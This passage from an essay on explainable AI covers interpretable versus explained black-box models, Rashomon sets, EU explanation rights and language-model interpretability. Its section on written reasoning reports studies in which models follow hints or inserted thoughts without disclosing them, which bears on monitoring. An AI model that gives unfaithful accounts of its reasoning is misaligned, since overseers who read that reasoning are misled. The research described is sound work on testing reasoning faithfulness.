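Rudin also objects that incomplete explanations may leave out what matters. In one example, the heatmap for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the heatmap for why it might show a flute. The heatmaps mark the parts of the image the network focuses on but don't show why it assigned one label rather than another. This is a good reason to distrust that kind of heatmap, but it doesn't apply to every partial explanation.

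Some researchers also defend approximations. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but not for satellite navigation. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses the same comparison to answer what the paper calls the "rationalization objection", which holds that a surrogate can't explain a black box because it performs a different calculation and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely learn from idealizations, models that deliberately misrepresent their subject in some respects. If idealizations can provide real understanding, a surrogate doesn't need perfect fidelity to do so.

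The reply shows that an inexact explanation can be useful, but engineers who use Newtonian physics know roughly where it stops working. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that users of an approximation must know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. In 2019 they found that researchers generally avoided testing this. Burger's surrogates suggest that the problem remains, because they matched a network far better across a neighbourhood than close to the point they were supposed to explain. An applicant who receives a list of LIME weights is not told where the approximation is unreliable. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also rejects strict fidelity as a standard, but argues for separating idealizations from deceptive explanations.

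*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) tests the idea by having GPT-4o, a language model, make predictions on artificial data using explanations of varying quality. Explanations with 10% noise led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, and on one measure the error fell from 3.36 with 10% noise to 0.98 with 1%. But the predictions came from a language model and the researchers added the noise themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who receive explanations with unknown faults. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. That is possible, but most of the user studies described earlier found no reliable gain, so a hospital shouldn't assume one.

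### Can testing replace understanding?

Another reply is that a black box can be used even though nobody understands it. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes a demanding standard of justification under which a system's advice must rest on causal knowledge of the field, which medicine often lacks. Doctors prescribe some treatments because trials show that they work, although nobody fully knows how. London argues that verified accuracy can likewise matter more than an explanation when a hospital judges an AI system. The philosopher Juan Durán similarly argues that reliable processes can produce knowledge. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, agree with Durán when the aim is only to predict.

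Rudin replies that a model with a good record may still fail in a new situation. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. In another case, a neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and identified the type of X-ray machine. Such a network could do well in tests and then fail at a hospital with different equipment.

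The comparison with medicines also sets a higher standard than most AI systems meet. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while developers usually measure accuracy on past records. In the pneumonia case, a trial might have exposed the asthma problem, but only by sending asthmatic patients home. Reading the model revealed the problem without that risk. This is probably the best argument for readable models in medicine, though it also supports post-hoc explanation. Rudin writes that even an explained black box would have revealed the "portable" problem.

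Doctors' preferences matter too. Some authors have called prioritizing readability in medicine a "lethal prejudice", because it may reduce accuracy. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build readable systems. A black box's extra accuracy is no help if doctors ignore the system. But people's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them, so a hospital should also test how well doctors perform with each system.

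In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks an explanation. This distinction seems reasonable, provided that doctors can overrule the system in practice. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that overruling it is harder than one might expect.

### Why accurate readable models might exist

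Rudin's argument also needs readable models to be available. In 2019, Rudin gave a technical reason to expect them. Data are finite, so many models often predict about equally well, and if this Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. For a family of models F and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

where L is the error on the training data. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

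Suppose the lender considers only rules that require some combination of steady income, low debt and no missed payments. There are eight such rules, from "lend to everyone" to "require all three". If the records contain equal numbers of all eight kinds of applicant, requiring all three gives no errors, and requiring any two misclassifies one applicant in eight. With a tolerance of 0.125, four of the eight rules are in the Rashomon set and the ratio is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, only one rule is in the set. The size of the Rashomon set therefore depends on how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose.

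Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove versions of the argument. In the easiest one to follow, the simple models are n models drawn at random from a complex family with Rashomon ratio r. The chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is then at least

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a ratio of 1% and 526 simple models, this is about 99.5%. With a ratio of 0.1%, it is only about 41%.

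Simple models are not random draws from complex ones, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. A more realistic theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that models close to each other have similar errors. A large enough Rashomon set must then contain several simple models. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the conditions are hard to verify for the many methods and datasets people use. "Simple" here means roughly that the model belongs to a smaller or less flexible family, so a person might still be unable to read it.

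*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why Rashomon sets might be large. The argument starts with randomness in the outcomes, such as whether a released prisoner happens to find a job. This noise makes a model's errors more variable. A model that is wrong about 10% of cases has an error variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a random 20% of the outcomes are reversed, it is wrong about 26% of the time and the variance rises to about 0.19. The higher variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new cases. Analysts who notice the gap switch to a simpler family of models, such as shallower decision trees, where a larger share of the models is about as good as the best one. The team observed this larger share on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

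The chain from noise to many good models to simple, accurate ones is plausible but only partly proved. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the first link as proved in specific cases and the second as a correlation.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) concludes more boldly that the Rashomon effect makes the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity disappear for noisy problems. Breiman, the statistician who named the effect in 2001, believed in the trade-off, and Rudin suggests this was because he compared black boxes only with linear models and greedy decision trees. In Rudin's view, very complex networks dominate in images and language because these have little noise; a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin adds that such networks haven't made real progress on many noisy problems "because they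 can't". This now looks too strong, since large pre-trained networks lead the rankings for tabular data, though those rankings don't separate noisy problems from others.

Rudin also has evidence from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A team including Rudin instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation. The team won a prize from FICO, and Rudin reports that black boxes were no more accurate on the data.

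A lender can check with little effort whether its own data are similar. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests training several very different kinds of model, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

### Equally good models that disagree

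Having many good models to choose from creates a problem for the people being scored. Each of the lender's three two-feature rules is wrong about a different kind of applicant. The rules are equally accurate and easy to read, but someone with a steady income and low debt who has missed a payment gets the loan under only one of them. A refused applicant can learn from the rule why they were refused, but not why the lender chose that rule.

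*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 features, which many people would call a glass box. External audits nevertheless found that it missed many people who went on to reoffend, and that its rate of false alarms differed significantly between nationals and foreigners. Using records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo built simpler point-based models that were more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups, and designed them so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise an inmate's risk score.

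This supports Rudin's belief that better readable models are often available, but it also shows that a readable model isn't necessarily fair. The new models agreed about individual inmates much more often than in the theoretical worst case. When the models disagree about an inmate, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk that any model predicts.

Disclosing several good models also creates a privacy risk. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) find in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a single short rule list reveals little about its training data but is easy to fool, because changing a few features can reverse its output. An organisation with several equally good models can switch to another after an attack, but publishing them all makes it easier for outsiders to reconstruct the training records.

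### What European law asks for

Rudin proposed two possible legal mandates. Under the stricter one, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed. Under the weaker one, organisations that introduced a black box would have to report how accurate readable models were. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because under the stricter one someone would have to decide how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal.

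European law instead regulates what people can find out about a decision. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

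The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. People need this information to exercise their right to contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

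For the loan model, a useful explanation might be: "You scored 40, and we lend at 60. If you had not missed a payment, you would have scored 80." The lender can get these numbers by running the model twice, even if nobody can understand how it works. The ruling therefore doesn't require a glass-box model, and publishing a complicated one would not be enough to comply. Because the ruling refers to the procedure "actually applied", an explanation that misdescribes the procedure would not qualify, which addresses part of Rudin's earlier worry.

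Trade secrets don't automatically override this right. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

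Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest. The date for Article 86 may therefore have changed, so anyone relying on the right would need to check the current version of the Act.

### What the choice leaves out

Fleisher calls a system interpretable if the relevant people can understand it, above all those affected by its decisions. On this view, opacity depends on people as well as the model, though the choice between explaining and replacing makes it sound like a property of the model alone. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer glass-box models where feasible but also deny that explainability belongs to the model alone.

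Treating explained black boxes and glass boxes as rivals also lets researchers skip tests of their own approach. They can publish a new post-hoc method without checking whether a readable model would work as well. Those who build readable models can count a model's rules or terms and assume that people will understand it, although participants in the apartment-price experiments overlooked an obvious error when they could see the model's weights. Both kinds of research would be more informative if they compared a glass box, an explained black box and an unexplained black box on the same task with the same users.

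Whether to replace a black box also depends on what the explanation is for. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents wanted explanations to help them understand patterns in data, and the same share wanted to increase trust. Debugging was a goal for 52.9%, and complying with regulations for only 8.8%. Replacing the black box makes debugging easier, for example, but it can't show that a pattern in the data is causal.

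A reliable model predicts what happens, and a faithful explanation describes how the model makes its predictions. Oh and Jin explain that, in science, even a perfect model with a perfect explanation would not show that the world works the same way. Their paper is about opaque models, but the asthma pattern shows that a readable model has the same limitation.

Other approaches start with what people need to do. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat explanation as communication. People usually ask why one thing happened and not another, expect a few relevant reasons, and then ask further questions. A loan applicant might ask why they were refused when their sister, with the same income and debt, was accepted. The lender could answer that only the applicant had missed a payment, and then discuss whether the record was correct. A surrogate instead gives an expert material from which to work out the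 answers.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, prioritizes contestability, which means that people can examine the reasoning behind a decision, find a specific point they disagree with and challenge it. Leonelli argues that post-hoc explanations can't support this, because someone who challenges a LIME explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. Leonelli proposes that experts specify the reasoning in advance as a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the relevant facts affect each other's probabilities. For a benefit claim, these facts might include employment, income and residence, and a claimant could dispute any of them or the links between them. A language model would extract the facts from documents and write up the result. Leonelli acknowledges that reliably translating ordinary language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

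But this criticism of post-hoc explanations is too broad. The statement that a missed payment reduced a score from 80 to 40 comes from the model, and an applicant can use it to dispute the payment record. It would not help someone who accepts the record but thinks one missed payment shouldn't lower the score by 40 points. That person needs the lender to justify the rule, which neither a readable formula nor a post-hoc method can do.

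Auditors can also look for unfair patterns without explaining any single prediction, as they did by comparing RisCanvi's false alarms for nationals and foreigners. The same comparison works on a black box if auditors can get its predictions and the real outcomes. Outcomes can take a long time to arrive, though. RisCanvi predicts whether someone will return to prison within five years of release, so auditors may need that long to measure a new version's error rates.

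## Does the division between black box and glass box hold for language models?

The division holds only partly for language models. Nobody can follow a large language model's computation all the way from prompt to answer, so in that sense all of them are black boxes. But researchers can run experiments on a model's internals, check the reasoning it writes before answering, or train it so that its last step is readable. Each approach lets them make some claims about how the model works, though so far fewer than they can make about a small scoring table.

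### Why the old terms fit badly

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to build many modern models, including language models, as glass boxes, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available. Publishing a language model's weights doesn't make the model readable.

Language models also write explanations of their own answers, and many now write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Models generate this text, which looks like the readable logic of a glass box, in the same way as any other text. Standard training doesn't guarantee that it describes the calculation behind the answer.

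A further complication is that people who audit AI systems use "black box" for a kind of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal values. Access and readability are separate matters:

| | White-box access | Black-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Loan formula | The auditor can read how it works | The auditor could read it if the lender disclosed it |
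| Language model | The auditor can experiment on the internals but can't read them | The auditor can only send prompts |

Granting "white-box access" to a language model does not make it a glass box, but the level of access determines which tests are possible. Experiments on a model's internals require its weights. Tests of its written reasoning require only prompts and the full text of that reasoning, though a company may provide a summary instead.

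### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. A single number in the list rarely matches a concept. Guide Labs sampled random neurons from three open models, looked up which tokens each promoted most, and found no clear pattern (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in each list, so concepts share numbers.

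A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. Researchers train it after the language model is finished. It converts the model's list x into a much longer list f, in which most entries should be zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, λ sets the penalty for non-zero entries of f, and the model learns W, b, D and c. Researchers call each entry of f a feature, although it is not an input variable like an applicant's income. They name each feature after the texts that activate it most, and can try to steer the language model by raising or lowering it. One well-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

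The loss rewards an accurate reconstruction from few entries, whether or not those entries are meaningful. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, therefore adds measures such as how well the features separate related concepts. It found that better scores on the usual measures don't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues (2025), compares sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for steering a model to write about a concept and for detecting a concept in text. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best detection methods subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

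*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues that found further problems. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and random autoencoders matched trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs, which wrote the citing paper, builds a competing kind of model and so has an interest in criticizing autoencoders, but AxBench's results also count against them.

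The features can also depend on the text used to find them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where researchers used chat transcripts to find a feature for refusing requests. The feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

The name researchers give a neuron can be wrong for a similar reason. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a neuron leads a model to translate "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it represents "male", the model is only translating a gender the sentence already gives. Before they can name the neuron, researchers need to test it on sentences about female doctors or about men who aren't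 doctors.

### Using what the network represents

Even if a concept is present in a model's internals, researchers may be unable to use it to correct the model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this with 400 patient messages. Doctors had judged that 144 of them described a hazard, but the language model Qwen 2.5 7B detected only 65 of these. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal values. Given one hazardous and one harmless message, the probe gave the hazardous one a higher score about 98% of the time.

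The paper calls the difference between the probe's 98% score and the model's 45% detection rate a gap between knowledge and action, but the two percentages measure different things. The data also made hazardous messages easier for the probe to identify. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A probe that detected only a message's source would score about 83%. The probe in the study did much better, but a probe can show only that the model contains information, not that the model uses it.

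Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the 79 missed hazards by raising the 20 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with hazards, but this corrected none of them. The result is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general, because the team trained this one on only 62,662 tokens and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a time, which is not very sparse.

A simpler method worked better. The team calculated the average difference in the model's internal values between detected and missed hazards, then added a large multiple of it to those values while the model wrote its answer. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct detections wrong. The team had calculated the difference from the same cases, so the method might do worse on new ones.

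### Circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job, such as identifying which person a sentence refers to. To find one, researchers often run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other and see whether the output changes. If it does, the part that produced the value probably contributes to the job.

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a circuit can do the job alone:

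faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole network) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the score on the task, and "nothing" is the network with all the relevant parts disabled. Suppose a network that calculates the loan score gives the successful applicant 80 points normally and 10 with those parts disabled. If a circuit that handles only low debt gives 40 points, its faithfulness is (40 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 0.43. MIB also tests whether methods can locate a given intermediate quantity inside a network. In that test, sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the network's ordinary neurons.

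More than one explanation can get a perfect faithfulness score. Suppose the loan network has two identical units, each of which outputs 40 when the applicant has a steady income and no missed payments, and the network uses the larger output. A circuit with only one of these units, whichever it is, gets all eight scores right and has a faithfulness of 1. Deleting either unit alone doesn't change the network's scores.

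Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in real models, where several features can seem to influence one behaviour and researchers have no principled way to identify the true cause. This resembles the Rashomon set problem, except that the competing explanations all concern a single model. How much this matters depends on the purpose. One circuit is enough to show how a network can do something, but an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to find every circuit that can produce it.

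### The reasoning a model writes

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning without examining its internals by changing the input in a way that affects the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models often chose (A) for the next question and justified it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Chen found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, compared with about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the method.

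*Lie to Me* (2026) adds six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, another claims that the model chose it in an earlier conversation, and others put it in the question's metadata or a supposed grading key. According to the paper, these hints are more explicit than those in the 2025 study, which may make models both follow and mention them more often. A higher rate of mentioning hints in the newer study would therefore not prove that models had improved.

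Multiple-choice questions have another weakness. If a model abandons the right answer for an unrelated reason and picks one of three wrong answers at random, it will choose the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, and includes only those that the model answers correctly without the hint. Its score is

acknowledgement rate = changed answers where the reasoning mentions the hint's influence / all changed answers

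where a changed answer is one that switches from the correct answer to the hinted one. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

Suppose a bank takes 100 loan applications that a language model judges correctly and adds a note to each saying that the branch manager expects the opposite decision. The model changes 30 decisions, and its written reasoning mentions the manager's influence in 12 of them, an acknowledgement rate of 40%. A second model changes only 2 decisions and never mentions the manager, so its rate is 0%, although the note misled it far less often. The bank needs to know both how often the note changes the decision and how often the reasoning mentions the manager's influence when it does.

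The score also doesn't penalize false admissions. A model that said the manager's note influenced its answer in every case, including those where the note made no difference, would score 100%. This matters because developers can train models to do well on such tests. *CRoS* presents a training method meant to make reasoning more faithful. Tests with hints that have no effect would help distinguish a real improvement from a habit of mentioning hints.

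Another test changes the reasoning instead of the question. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts into the model's reasoning a thought that it should leave out an expected answer, such as Einstein. Some inserted thoughts give a mild reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups have misused Einstein's name, while others are extreme, such as a declared hatred of humans. The paper concludes that the reasoning affects the answer but models don't disclose this.

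If so, a model's written reasoning helps shape its decision, and someone monitoring the model could learn something useful from it. But asking the model afterwards why it answered as it did is a poor substitute for reading the original reasoning. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because the researchers wrote the inserted thoughts, and a model might treat its own differently.

None of these tests can certify a particular explanation. If a model's reasoning mentions the manager's note, the bank knows that the reasoning includes one influence, but not whether it leaves out others. The acknowledgement rate measures how often the model acknowledged one type of hint, and may not apply to influences that nobody thought to test, such as an applicant's surname.

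### Training with fewer connections

Researchers can also make the network easier to analyse before they look for circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need.

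The circuit that remained for quotation marks is small enough to describe. One part detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a third copies this information to the place where the quotation ends. The circuit works with the rest of the network disabled, and the rest of the network fails at the task without it. Both tests are needed because an incomplete circuit can pass the first. In the loan network with two identical units, a circuit containing only one of them would work on its own, but the network would also work without it, because the other unit does the same job.

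The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. But making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, though the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Current language models have far more weights than that, and a readable circuit for quotation marks doesn't explain how even a small model does everything else.

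### Steerling's concept layer

Guide Labs makes only the last step readable, but in a much larger model. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters that passes its predictions through a layer of concepts. The model adapts the concept bottleneck described earlier to general text.

The company first used a language model to tag passages from 6.6 million documents. It then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts and trained a classifier to label the rest of the training text. The concepts range from broad subjects, such as sports, to matters of style, such as sarcasm. Each label indicates that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but doesn't identify the words that express it.

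Steerling then predicts a token in four steps:

1. An ordinary neural network with 32 layers turns the text into a list of numbers, h. This part is as hard to follow as in any other language model.
2. The concept layer gives each of the 33,732 named concepts a value between 0 and 1, and does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model developed during training. For each token, it uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.
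3. Each concept has its own list of numbers. The layer multiplies these lists by the concepts' values, adds them up and subtracts the total from h. Whatever remains, ε, goes into a leftover channel.
4. The model adds up the contributions from the concepts and the leftover channel to get a score for each possible token.

The score for token y is

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

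where kᵢ is the value of named concept i and Kᵢ is its list of numbers, uⱼ and Uⱼ are the same for unnamed concept j, and W_y is the list for token y. A reader can see exactly how many points each concept added or subtracted.

The exact sum alone proves little, because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were meaningless. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that if the leftover channel carried most of the information, the result would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". The value of the explanation therefore depends on how much that channel carries and whether the concept names are right.

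### How much passes through the leftover channel?

About 12% by the company's measure, or 11% after the model was trained to follow instructions. The measure compares the sizes of the three parts of the score, ignoring their signs:

concept share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |leftover|)

The average was 87.6% before instruction training and 89.3% after. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't measure how much of a prediction depends on concepts named from the start.

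Ignoring the signs can also make the leftover channel look less important than it is. Suppose the named concepts add 6 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the leftover channel adds 1. The concept share is 11/12, or 92%, but the leftover channel contributes half of the final score of 2 points.

A better test is to remove the channel. Guide Labs reports that doing so had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks, which is good evidence that the concepts carry most of the information those tasks need. But in a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% when the model was trained without the channel and 36% when it was trained with it. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design that had no leftover channel. Guide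 Labs added one to Steerling, which suggests that even 135,000 concepts don't capture everything a model needs.

### Are the concept names right?

Many of the concept names seem to be roughly right. Guide Labs took a sample of named concepts, found the tokens each one promoted most, and asked a language model to rate how well those tokens matched the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, or 3.81 after instruction training. Nothing in the main training directly rewarded this match, so the result is meaningful, but with an average of 3.8, many of the names could still be poor.

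The company also tested the names on people. Nine participants saw lists of words associated with 100 concepts in the training text. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and found the list incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Names from the company's software scored 3.98 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and at most 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts.

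This study shows that the concept names suit the text, but it doesn't rule out leakage inside Steerling, the usual weakness of concept bottlenecks. In the paper's example, a value called "sports" could also carry information about gender. Guide Labs trains the named and unnamed concepts to carry separate information, but its measure of their overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 with instruction training.

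Steerling's average error in detecting concepts, 0.002, also needs careful interpretation, because most concepts are absent from most passages and a model can get a low error by nearly always predicting "absent". If a typical passage had ten labels, a program that gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0027. Steerling rates a passage containing a concept above one without it about 96% of the time, which is a more informative figure.

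The unnamed concepts get names afterwards, based on the tokens they promote most. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings or the word "you" in six languages. But as a group they scored lower than the named concepts on the company's measure of coherence, typically 0.20 to 0.30 against 0.35 to 0.45. Naming them is a post-hoc explanation, so a supposedly glass-box layer still depends partly on the post-hoc methods it was meant to replace.

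### Can people control the model through its concepts?

If the concepts do what their names suggest, changing one should change the output in a predictable way. After the first long training run, the developers could not activate about a third of the less common concepts by adding each concept's list of numbers to the model's internal values, however strongly they added it. So they then trained the model specifically to respond to such changes.

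Guide Labs tested the result with a procedure based on AxBench, in which a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept and reads well. The extra training raised steering's combined score from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. But describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that training, so steering did not clearly beat the simplest alternative, even with concepts built into the model.

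An outside test was less favourable. Basu and colleagues tried to correct Steerling's mistakes on hazardous messages that a doctor had written for their study by changing the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Setting these concepts to zero fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Setting them to high values taken from the correct detections fixed 19 and spoiled 24. Setting random concepts to zero fixed 26 and spoiled 29, and the difference between hazard concepts and random ones was not statistically significant.

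Setting the hazard concepts to zero fixed almost as many mistakes as raising them, although it should have made hazards harder to detect. The changes may have disrupted the model without acting on any idea of danger. Random variation could also explain the result, because Steerling's original answers involved random sampling and might have differed on a second attempt. Basu and colleagues also describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, but they cover all kinds of text. The test does show that a concept with a suitable name isn't necessarily a reliable control.

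Guide Labs also offers to trace outputs to training data. Its February announcement described finding the data that "drove the output", but the software only retrieves passages that resemble the output, and the later paper says this doesn't show that they influenced it.

### What readability costs

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. It scored higher than LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B but well below the best of the six, OLMo 2, at 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

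These comparisons can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer, because the models also differ in their training data and design. Guide Labs therefore trained smaller models with and without the layer on the same data. Ismail and colleagues found that they had nearly the same accuracy at each of three sizes. The later paper reports a small drop in performance that didn't grow as the models used more computation, and the layer accounts for only about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of the gap is therefore more likely due to less training than to readability.

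The company concludes that a readable model as capable as the leading ones is feasible. Its trends point in that direction, but they come from far smaller models. "Readable" here means only that people can trace an output to specified things such as concepts, not that they can understand the entire model. Someone reading Steerling's explanation of a refused loan might learn that a concept called "missed payments" lowered the score for the word "approved". To find out why the model applied that concept, they would still need a post-hoc method for the 32 layers before it.
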